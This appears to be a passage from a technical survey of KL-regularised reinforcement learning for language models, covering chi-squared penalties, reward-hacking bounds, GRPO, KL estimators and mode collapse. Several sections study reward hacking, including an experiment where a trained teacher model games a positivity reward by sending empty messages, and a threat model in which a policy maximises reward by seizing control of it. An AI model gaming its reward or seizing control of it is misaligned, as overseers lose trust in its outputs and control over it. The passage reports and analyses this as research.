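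Huang and colleagues prove that, after training on n comparisons, χPO's average gold reward falls short of any given policy's by at most a constant times √(C log N/n). Here C is that policy's average probability ratio to the base model, which equals 1 + χ², and N is the number of policies the network could represent. χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose texts the data cover well. Guarantees for DPO require data that cover every policy the network could represent, including bad ones.

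An example with four possible answers illustrates the difference between DPO and χPO. The base model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. The fourth answer is also worth 0. In about one in seven datasets of 1,000 comparisons, neither rare answer appears, and the reward model may then mix them up. If it does, and β is 0.032, DPO's target gives the worthless rare answer more than 99.9% of the probability, while χPO's gives it 0.8%. DPO does much better with a larger β, but even at its best setting its reward is 0.03 below the safe answer's, compared with 0.004 below for χPO at 0.032.

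The guarantee holds only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the network can represent the ideal policy, and training finds the exact optimum of the loss. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities a developer doesn't know.

The theorem is also less useful for long texts. The average of a ratio is at least the exponential of its average logarithm, so a policy 10 nats from the base model has a C of at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C, so the theorem guarantees little about policies as far from the base model as those of Ziegler and colleagues.

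### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, arrived at chi-squared by a different argument. They call a reward a proxy only if it correlates with the gold reward on the base model's behaviour, and they define reward hacking as training on the proxy that leaves the gold reward below the base model's. Because C is rare, the flawed proxy in the running example has a correlation of 0.85 with the gold reward, but training on it can still lead to reward hacking.

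If the correlation is ρ, and each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base model, they prove that

gold gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²(π‖a))]

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the gold reward must rise by at least 1 standard deviation. With the same correlation and proxy gain, the guaranteed gain falls to zero when chi-squared reaches about 11. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, chi-squared is at least 22,000, and the proxy would have to rise by more than 89 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any gain in gold reward.

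Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there are cases where a better policy exists but the bound is never positive. The theorem can be used to verify an improvement after training, but it doesn't guarantee that an improvement is available.

They tested both penalties in reinforcement learning, using a large reward model as the gold reward and a smaller one as the proxy. These are the median language model results over five runs at the best penalty coefficient.

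| Training | Gold reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.37 | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Each penalty prevented the collapse. The chi-squared penalty's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between KL runs, so its greater consistency is the better reason to prefer it. A developer could identify the best coefficient only with access to the gold reward.

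The other four tests were simulations, including traffic control and insulin dosing, in which an agent takes many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising changes in the situations the agent reached helped more in these tests than penalising changes in its individual actions. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step was close to the base policy in its individual actions, but it left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that writes a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

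### What a base model can't rule out

The work described so far assumes that the base model is trustworthy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025) also questions that assumption. Developers usually trust the behaviour of the people whose text the base model learned to predict. Pretraining makes the forward KL from those people to the base model small, and fine-tuning keeps the policy's KL from the base model small, but together these don't keep the policy close to the people. If people never do a certain thing and the base model does it once in a million attempts, a policy that copies the base model exactly has zero KL from the base model and infinite KL from the people.

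Cohen and colleagues study an idealised base model called Solomonoff induction. It predicts with a weighted mixture of every computable explanation of the data, in which shorter programs start with more weight and explanations that predict well gain weight. For any explanation of how people behave, there is a variant that agrees with it until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts actions that maximise the reward. Both predict the past data equally well, however much of it there is, so the variant has less weight only because it is longer. If the addition takes 20 bits, the variant has about a millionth of the original's weight, and a policy that follows it after the event has a KL divergence from the base model of at most about 14 nats.

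The theorem states that a policy can achieve near-optimal reward with a KL divergence that depends on the length of the shortest program describing the reward, the event and the level of reward sought. This divergence doesn't depend on how well the people in the training data behaved or how long the policy acts. More training data helps only by including more of the simple events, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows extraordinarily slowly.

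This is dangerous only if getting near-optimal reward involves bad behaviour, as it would if the surest way to get it were to seize control of the reward, and if the optimiser is capable enough to find such a plan. The divergence is also small only relative to a lifetime of actions. Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part of the program as small, enough for a search procedure and a few rules. But even 100 characters of code at 8 bits each could add as much as 555 nats of divergence, about the same as 55 separate answers at 10 nats each.

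### The silent teacher

No current system comes close to those conditions, so the accompanying experiment tested the weaker claim that training will amplify simple behaviour to which the base model gives too much probability. Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral, an open language model, write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and they trained the teacher's side with PPO. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply sounded.

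An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. It either stopped the policy from learning or became negligible once the policy found a high reward. The researchers therefore built a network that couldn't exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token transcript.

With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, and the classifier scored each one a neutral 0.5. Because empty turns are short, many of them fit into one transcript, and the rewards added up. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, the base model also predicted more empty turns, so continuing added little more. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained teacher better than the 20-nat one in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat one in 85%.

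Cohen and colleagues point out that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and they doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the base model. Silence was at least as frequent in longer transcripts with the same total KL budget, even though the KL per token was lower, so they advise developers to watch the total.

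The experiment confirms only part of the argument. Silence is simple, but not because it maximises this reward, so the link between high reward and short programs remains untested. The reward also had an ordinary design fault, since it increased with the number of replies. The researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs as insufficiently optimised because it earned much less reward than the others, so a poor optimiser can miss the exploit. PPO could find silence gradually because empty turns already occurred under the base model and each one made the next more likely. It would have no such gradual path to a text with a one-in-a-billion chance under the base model.

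Cohen and colleagues prove that replacing the KL limit with a limit on total variation distance would be worse, because the fine-tuned model would become more likely to take only those actions that maximise the flawed reward. This holds even when the base model copies the trusted people perfectly.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base model instead. Their "pessimistic" model gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of the trusted people's behaviour assigns to it. If the true explanation is among those considered, a policy close to this model is at least as close to how the trusted people behave. The model's probabilities can sum to less than one, and the policy uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. Nobody knows how to compute such a model at scale, and they are reluctant to endorse a small collection of models as a substitute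 where failure could be catastrophic.

A commenter on LessWrong's page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested applying the KL check to summaries of the text as well as to its tokens, since a strange conversation might have a strange summary, but noted that this would need testing. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead changes the agent's beliefs about reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward possible, so after a long run of high rewards it becomes averse to novel schemes.

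## Reasoning training weakens the penalty, 2024 to 2026

Much of the case for staying close to the base model is that a policy can exploit flaws in its reward. From 2024, developers increasingly trained language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions. A typical checker reads the final answer from a marked place in the model's solution and compares it with the stored one. It gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so a persuasive wrong answer earns nothing. Many groups responded by making the KL penalty very small or removing it.

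### Comparing answers within a group

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Unlike PPO, it has no value function. One training step works as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the checker scores each one.
2. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, and every token in the answer receives the same advantage.
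3. The program adjusts the policy with PPO's clipped objective, from which it subtracts β times an estimate of the KL divergence at each token.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the checker's scores have no effect on the update.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training maximises. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that, with a right-or-wrong reward, the average update raises 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the policy's chance of answering the question correctly. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%. The same small gain in p therefore counts about five times as much at 1% as at 50%.

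GRPO also puts the KL term in the loss, the quantity that the program differentiates, whereas Ziegler and colleagues subtracted it from the reward. According to *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), developers of reasoning models often choose this placement to avoid penalising long answers.

### Why developers dropped the term

*DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, used 0.001. If the reward for a correct answer is 1 and the penalty applies to whole texts, a β of 0.001 lowers the objective by only 0.1 for a policy that is 100 nats from the base model.

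Others removed the KL penalty altogether. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, argued that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning must move far from its starting point. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced a variant called Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that the penalty keeps a policy within the range where a learned reward model is accurate, so it isn't needed when the reward comes from fixed rules. Removing it also saves the memory and computation needed to run the base model.

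These arguments concern drift and over-optimisation, but not variety. A perfect checker still gives B and C the same score in the three-answer example, so it can't stop a policy from losing C. DAPO addresses variety by changing the clipping. With PPO's usual limit of 20%, the objective gives no further gain for raising a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. DAPO raises the upper limit and keeps the lower one unchanged, so the probabilities of unlikely tokens can rise further in each round.

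Some large training runs still include a KL term, as Zhang and Ba (2026) note in *EMA Policy Gradient*. In its report on V3.2 (2025), DeepSeek keeps the term but says that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. OpenAI's system card for o1, its first reasoning model, gives neither the training objective nor a coefficient, so outsiders can't tell from it whether OpenAI used a penalty.

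### Lost entropy and repeated attempts

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured entropy during this kind of training in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Without any countermeasure, entropy fell sharply early in training, and performance levelled off as it ran out. They fitted the relation

performance = −a exp(H) + b

where H is the policy's entropy per token and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. On this fit, performance can't exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. The curve describes training runs without a countermeasure, so it doesn't show that every method must pay for accuracy with entropy.

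Lower entropy does little harm if the model still solves the same problems. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has probability p of solving a given problem on each independent attempt, its probability of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises this to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other.

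| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a crossover of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but their base models solved more when given many. The researchers concluded that training had mostly made the models more likely to use reasoning the base models could already produce.

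In reply, Wen and colleagues (2025) questioned the measure, arguing that a base model given many attempts sometimes reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts in which both the reasoning and the answer were correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model. Another reply, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), trained a model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed to solve however many attempts it had.

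These results are compatible because Yue and colleagues studied what common training recipes had achieved, while *ProRL* showed that a different recipe could do more. *ProRL* changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the KL penalty contributed.

Pass@k also does not measure mode collapse in general, because it reflects lost variety only when a problem goes unsolved as a result. In the three-answer example, the B-only policy has lost a correct answer but still has a perfect pass@k for every k.

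### Three estimates of one divergence

A program that uses a KL term has to estimate it from sampled texts. Three common estimates, which John Schulman described in a blog post, use the ratio of the base model's probability to the policy's, ρ = a(x)/π(x):

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = (log ρ)²/2

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

In the first section's example, the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Its exact KL divergence from the base model is 0.109 nats.

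| Estimate | If A is sampled | If B is sampled | If C is sampled | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.336 | 0.393 | 1.204 | 0.109 | 0.501 |
| k2 | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.725 | 0.132 | 0.198 |
| k3 | 0.064 | 0.068 | 0.504 | 0.109 | 0.132 |

The k1 estimate is the noisy log ratio from the first section. The k2 estimate is never negative, but here its average is 20% too high. The k3 estimate adds ρ − 1 to k1, which reduces the noise without changing the average, because ρ averages Σ a(x) = 1 over the policy's samples. GRPO uses k3, which looks like the best choice for reporting the divergence.

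### A correct value with the wrong gradient

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the best estimate of the value can be a poor choice for training. For an unbiased estimate k(x), the gradient has the same two parts as for any reward that depends on the policy:

∇KL(π‖a) = E[∇k(x)] + E[k(x) ∇log π(x)]

A program that differentiates k(x) on texts it has already sampled computes only the part with ∇k(x). The three estimates then behave differently.

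- For k1, ∇k(x) is ∇log π(x), which averages to zero. The penalty adds noise and has no other average effect.
- For k2, ∇k(x) is log[π(x)/a(x)] ∇log π(x). This is the remaining part of the gradient for k1, so its average is the correct gradient of KL(π‖a), even though k2 is a biased estimate of the value.
- For k3, the average is −Σ a(x) ∇log π(x), which is the gradient of forward KL from the base model, KL(a‖π).

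With one adjustable score per answer, the average gradients in the example are as follows. Training moves each score in the opposite direction.

| Differentiated estimate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.223 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| k3 | −0.200 | 0.130 | 0.070 |

Here k2 and k3 nearly agree because the policy is close to the base model, but they differ more when it is further away. If the policy's probabilities are 0.001, 0.989 and 0.01, k2 raises the score of the wrong answer A with a force of 0.008, and k3 with a force of 0.70. Most of k3's force comes from the one sample in a thousand that is A, which k3 weights by 700.

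The two penalties also have different targets. With β at 0.1, the intended target gives the wrong answer about once in 9,400 attempts, while the target under forward KL from the base model gives it 6.8% of the time. The forward KL rate shrinks with β and would be 0.07% at DeepSeek-R1's value of 0.001.

Tang and Munos call the effect of k3 incidental because it comes entirely from ρ − 1, the term added to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any number λ would leave the estimate unbiased but multiply the penalty's gradient by λ, so setting λ to zero would remove the penalty's effect.

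In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics with β at 0.001. Differentiating k3 gave about the same reward at each divergence as the correct gradient did, while differentiating k1 needed the most divergence to reach a given reward. In another, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising KL, starting far from the target. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but differentiating k3 made little progress. They expect the choice of gradient to matter more in long reasoning runs, which can move far from the base model, than it did in their short mathematics run.

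A program that treats each token separately makes a further error. A token affects the divergence at its own position and also which tokens come later, so its correct weight is the sum of the log ratios from that position to the end of the text. In the earlier three-token example, the log ratios were 0.693, −0.288 and 1.099.

| Token | Its own log ratio | Sum to the end of the text |
|---|---|---|
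| 1 | 0.693 | 1.504 |
| 2 | −0.288 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

Treating each token's penalty separately encourages token 2, because the base model assigns it a higher probability than the policy does. Using the full sum instead discourages token 2, because it led to a token with low probability under the base model.

### In the reward or in the loss

When the penalty is part of the reward, the program treats the estimate as a fixed number and multiplies it by ∇log π(x). This product gives the part of the gradient that is omitted when the program differentiates the estimate directly. For k1, this product gives the whole gradient, so Ziegler and colleagues' version was correct.

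In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the two placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They used β between 0.05 and 1, and the penalty measured distance from the initial model.

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct gradient; training was stable | Zero on average; training was unstable at several values of β |
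| k3 | Wrong gradient; training partly or fully collapsed | Forward KL at each token; training was stable |

When the model makes a single choice, the collapse with k3 in the reward can be explained by splitting the gradient of KL(π‖a) into two parts. One part comes from differentiating k3 and equals the gradient of KL(a‖π). The other comes from using k3 in the reward, so it equals the gradient of KL(π‖a) − KL(a‖π). Minimising this difference rewards the policy for raising KL(a‖π), the forward KL from the base model, so once an answer has become rare enough, the penalty makes it rarer.

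Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward did better. With β at 0.05, it scored on average 6% higher in relative terms with Qwen on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. With Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Larger penalties generally lowered performance under both versions.

This advice doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, because Shah and colleagues used an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* argues that a penalty in the reward distorts GRPO's objective because it changes the group's average and standard deviation. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct, two with log ratios of 10 and two with 20. With β at 0.001, their rewards become 0.99 and 0.98. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are 1 and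 −1, whatever positive value β has. A penalty meant to be tiny then has as much influence as the checker's reward has on other questions.

The remedy in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* is to compute the advantage from the checker's scores alone, then subtract from each token's advantage β times the sum of the log ratios from that token onward. In the paper's main test with a large model, this improved pass@16 and kept entropy higher and drift lower than the usual KL term in the loss.

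Zhang and Ba recommend the opposite treatment of later tokens. They argue that reasoning texts are long and the rewards reliable, so the penalty should act on each token separately, even though this doesn't give the exact gradient of the stated objective. If each token adds 0.01 nats and β is 0.05, the summed penalty on the opening token is about 0.5 in a 1,000-token text and 5 in a 10,000-token text, compared with a reward of 1. Shah and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their main experiments, which may partly explain why they found the full sum helpful.

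Zhang and Ba's evidence is less direct. On questions that required a search engine, GRPO answered 31.2% correctly, while WARP, a method that penalises whole texts, answered 10.6% correctly. WARP is a separate training method, so the gap can't all be attributed to how it applies the penalty.

### Variety bought with accuracy

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a correctly implemented penalty helps, in a setting simple enough for proofs. A model receives a start and a destination in a network of nodes and must write a path between them. Several paths may be valid, and the reward is 1 for any of them and 0 otherwise.

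They prove that without a penalty, variety is expected to keep falling, or at best stay level, even after every answer is correct. For example, suppose B and C each have a probability of one half and both earn a reward of 1. The algorithm samples one of them and raises its probability, say to 0.73. Whichever it samples, the split becomes less even, and that answer is more likely to be sampled again. The updates to each answer average to zero, but chance alone drives the policy toward one of them.

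The proof assumes that rewards have no baseline. In GRPO, each answer in an all-correct group has zero advantage, so this random drift stops once the policy makes no mistakes. The policy can still lose variety while some answers in each group are wrong.

With a penalty, the best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each next node by exp(v/β), where v is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path. The penalty keeps valid steps that are unlikely under the base model from disappearing, but also makes it hard for them to become common. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains some conflicting published results, since the penalty helps when the base model is already capable and hinders training when it is weak.

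A test of the theory used a one-layer model on a network of 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, training accuracy reached 100%, but the model eventually wrote only one distinct path for each pair of nodes across 100 samples. Accuracy on new pairs fell as this variety disappeared. A larger penalty kept more paths but lowered training accuracy and limited how much accuracy on new pairs could improve.

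The trade-off is avoidable in this setting. Q-learning, which estimates the future value of each step, kept its variety and matched the unpenalised policy's training accuracy. But it needed a reward for each step, and failed almost completely with a reward only for the finished path.

### ARMOR's test of the penalty

Huang and colleagues tested the penalty at the point where further training starts to reduce accuracy on new problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, which has no KL term. Reward on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose and then fell. The checker was exact on both sets, so this differs from the over-optimisation in earlier sections. The model had learned habits that earned reward on the training problems but didn't generalise to new ones.

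They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, at step 140, using it as the anchor. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy improved briefly and then declined. With β at 1, it neither collapsed nor improved.

Stronger penalties greatly reduced the policy's reverse KL from the anchor but reduced forward KL much less. Huang and colleagues concluded that reverse KL allows the policy to concentrate on a few shortcuts. However, their main runs used k3 in the loss, which has the gradient of forward KL at each token, and runs with k2, which has the gradient of reverse KL, gave similar results. The direction of the divergence therefore can't be the whole explanation. Both versions act only on texts that the policy still generates, so neither can restore a line of reasoning that the policy no longer starts.

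Their own method, ARMOR, addresses this by adding one correct answer written by the anchor model to the policy's group for each question. It also optimises a mixture of the policy and the anchor, α π + (1 − α) a, where a now stands for the anchor. The mixture relaxes the clipping for tokens to which the anchor assigns high probability.

The added answers link ARMOR to distribution matching. ARMOR samples from the anchor and discards wrong answers, so the answers it keeps follow the anchor's distribution restricted to correct answers, which is the target GDC would use for a right-or-wrong filter. ARMOR doesn't minimise forward KL from that target, because GRPO-style advantages still determine each answer's weight, but it does add solutions that the policy may have stopped producing.

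The next table compares the best DAPO checkpoint with the best checkpoint after further training with ARMOR. Accuracy is the average over three sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | DAPO, accuracy | ARMOR, accuracy | DAPO, pass@16 | ARMOR, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.6% | 45.8% | 60.5% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 45.6% | 54.3% | 70.6% | 72.2% |

Adding the anchor's answers alone stopped the decline, but accuracy then levelled off at a lower value. Using the mixture alone raised peak accuracy but didn't prevent a later collapse. The gains were much smaller when ARMOR was combined with QAE, another training algorithm, and scores on general tests fell slightly. Huang and colleagues chose checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which favours that test, though results on the other two tests also improved. These figures don't compare the trained models with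 their original base models, so they don't settle the dispute over pass@k.

### An anchor that moves

An anchor fixed at the start eventually holds back a policy that has improved on it. ARMOR did better when Huang and colleagues periodically replaced the anchor with the current policy, a practice they take from DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and Ba move it gradually instead, by averaging the parameters of successive policies:

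new anchor = η × old anchor + (1 − η) × policy

At the recommended setting, where η is 0.99 and the anchor is updated every ten steps, the anchor trails a steadily moving policy by about 1,000 steps, so the penalty mainly limits how fast the policy moves.

Resetting the reference model during training removes the limit on total drift from the original model. If training reaches its target distribution before each reset, n rounds with coefficient β have the same final target as a single run with β/n, because each round multiplies a text's probability by another factor of exp(r(x)/β). Ten rounds with β at 1 therefore end where one run with β at 0.1 would. Developers can't rely on a penalty with a moving reference to protect against the flawed rewards described in the previous section.

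With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the moving anchor raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 50.3% under GRPO to 52.8%, and it also improved pass@16. Zhang and Ba found that a small positive β was necessary to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters.

On the search questions, the moving anchor raised GRPO's score from 31.2% to 34.8%. A better estimate of the divergence raised the score more. Zhang and Ba computed the KL exactly over the 32 most likely tokens at each position and sampled one token to represent the rest. The score rose to 42.3% with forward KL from the anchor, but only to 36.4% with reverse KL.

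Entropy probably explains much of this gap. Forward KL kept entropy higher for most of training, and reverse KL reached 42.5% when Zhang and Ba added a term that moves probability away from the most likely tokens.

Asynchronous training gives some systems a practical reason to choose another anchor. One set of machines writes answers with an older copy of the policy while another updates the current copy. Shah and colleagues found that such training could become unstable without a penalty, and that either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it at a β of 0.005. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proposes measuring the divergence from the older copy that wrote each answer. He rearranges the formula for the target distribution, much as DPO does, and fits the policy's log ratios to it by least squares. His token-level version needs only one answer per question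 and no value function.

Shah and colleagues trained stably while penalising distance from the base model, but when Huang and colleagues used the same anchor, performance deteriorated rapidly. The results differ because the policies were at different distances from the base model when the penalty began. Shah and colleagues' policies started at the base model, where the penalty is zero. Huang and colleagues added the penalty after 140 steps of training without it, when the policy had already moved away, so it pulled the policy back toward a weaker model.

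## The penalised objective is found to favour few answers, 2025 to 2026

Most explanations for the loss of variety in tuned models concern training that fails to reach its target. In 2025 GX-Chen and colleagues instead studied the target itself, which is the policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised reward. They found that, with settings developers commonly use, this policy often gives nearly all its probability to one answer. In those cases, a better optimiser would make the tuned model less varied by bringing it closer to the target.

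### Two answers under the target

In the formula for the target of KL-penalised training, dividing one text's probability by another's cancels Z:

p(x)/p(y) = [a(x)/a(y)] × exp([r(x) − r(y)]/β)

A developer can therefore calculate this ratio without knowing Z.

If B and C have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and only the base model's ratio remains, so B stays nine times as likely as C for any β.

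If the rewards differ, the result depends heavily on β. Suppose C is slightly better than B and earns 1.1, while B earns 1.0.

| β | Factor favouring C, exp(0.1/β) | Ratio of C to B in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.30 |
| 0.0455 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | about 2,400 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 3 × 10⁴² |

The two answers are equally likely when β log 9 equals the reward difference of 0.1. As β falls below that point, the probability of B soon becomes negligible. A large β keeps both answers, but it also keeps the wrong answer.

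GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs. Two groups of outputs had high rewards, 0.75 and 1.0, and the base model favoured the lower-scoring group by a factor of about 6.7. The formula predicts that the policy should switch to favouring the higher-scoring group when β falls below 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. A policy trained with an entropy bonus and no KL penalty is just as sensitive to small differences in reward.

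The argument is stronger for unequal rewards than for equal ones. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), lists equal rewards among the settings in which the target tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region. But with equal rewards, the target is exactly as varied among correct answers as the base model was, so it is narrow only if the base model already strongly preferred one of them. Equal rewards can explain why training never makes C more common relative to B, but not why a policy would lose C altogether.

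### Why a forward KL penalty is not forward KL matching

The labels "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. When a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, minimising reverse KL puts it on one peak and minimising forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a model flexible enough to represent both peaks can match them with either form of KL.

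The labels are even less reliable when forward KL is a penalty added to a reward. With one adjustable score per answer, the expected push on each score is:

- p(x) − π(x), when training minimises forward KL from a fixed target, KL(p‖π);
- π(x)(r(x) − r̄) + β(a(x) − π(x)), when training maximises reward with a forward KL penalty, β KL(a‖π).

Could the second expression be a multiple, c, of the first for some suitable target? That target would have to satisfy

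c p(x) = β a(x) + π(x)(r(x) − r̄ + c − β)

The right-hand side contains π(x), so the supposed target would change whenever the policy did. The policy can drop out only when all rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this more generally. The penalised objective still has a best policy, given by the forward KL formula from *Beyond Reverse KL*, but training doesn't approach it by reducing a forward KL divergence from any fixed distribution.

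Suppose the policy has almost reached the B-only policy and β is 0.01. Minimising forward KL from the two-answer target would push up C's score with a force of 0.1 and would not change A's. The forward KL penalty pushes up C's score with a force of 0.0003 and A's with a force of 0.007. The penalty restores answers in proportion to how often the base model gave them, and the reward pushes A back down only after A has become more common.

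GX-Chen and colleagues also show that, under a forward KL penalty, the best policy can produce texts to which the base model gives zero probability, if those texts have a higher reward than any the base model could write. Forward KL is an average over the base model's texts, so it depends very little on what else the policy writes. For example, a policy might copy the base model half the time and otherwise write a 24-token string of gibberish like the one in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment. If the base model gives each of those tokens a probability of one in a hundred, the policy's reverse KL is about 55 nats, while its forward KL is only 0.69.

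*Beyond Mode Collapse* and *The Choice of Divergence*, both presented at conferences in 2026, still describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and link this to the loss of variety. Go and colleagues' test gives them some support. It used a target that the policy could represent exactly, and entropy under reverse KL fell before it recovered. The direction of the divergence from a fixed target can therefore affect training even when it doesn't change the best policy.

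### Raising the reward of rare good answers

If the reward and the base model determine the target, a developer can change the target by changing the reward. Setting p(C)/p(B) to 1 in the ratio formula gives

r(C) − r(B) = β log[a(B)/a(C)] = β log 9

C needs a bonus of 0.22 when β is 0.1, and 0.022 when β is 0.01. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the method GX-Chen and colleagues propose, calculates this bonus for every good answer in a batch:

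1. The program finds the answers whose reward is at least a threshold τ.
2. Among these, it chooses the answer that is most likely under the base model as the anchor, z.
3. It replaces the reward of each good answer x with r(z) + β log[a(z)/a(x)].
4. It leaves the other rewards unchanged and trains as usual.

In the target distribution, the bonus cancels the differences between the base model's probabilities for the good answers, so each good answer has the same weight, a(z) exp(r(z)/β). With β at 0.1, B and C each get almost half the probability, and A gets about 0.006%.

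Losing C also lowers the score more under MARA. The B-only policy scores 0.69β below the best policy, instead of 0.105β. MARA evens out B and C more than Ko and colleagues' flattening, which would leave B three times as likely as C.

MARA, however, gives up some of the base model's protection. If the checker wrongly accepts C, the ordinary target limits C to about 10% of the output at small β, but MARA raises it to 50%. Any strange text that scores above the threshold becomes as likely as the most natural good answer. MARA also ignores differences in quality above the threshold, which helps if those differences are noise but does harm if they are real.

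Another difficulty is that MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than of kinds of answer. If B can be written in 100 acceptable ways and C in only one, the target gives B 99% of the probability.

### MARA on integers, chat and molecules

GX-Chen and colleagues first asked Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, for a random integer, either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct. Across several β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two answers almost equally often and still learned the format.

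The ordinary target doesn't fully explain these collapses, so what happened during training must have mattered too. With equal rewards, the target keeps the base model's ratio and never makes 2 the more likely answer, yet "usually" implies that some runs settled on 2. The penalty was also weak, with β between 0.001 and 0.03 in the main comparison, so a collapsed policy scored almost as well as the target under the objective.

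For open-ended chat, they trained Qwen3-1.7B against a learned reward model and scored the results with a different one. They added MARA to the ordinary RLOO algorithm.

| Model | Score from the other reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Variety in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
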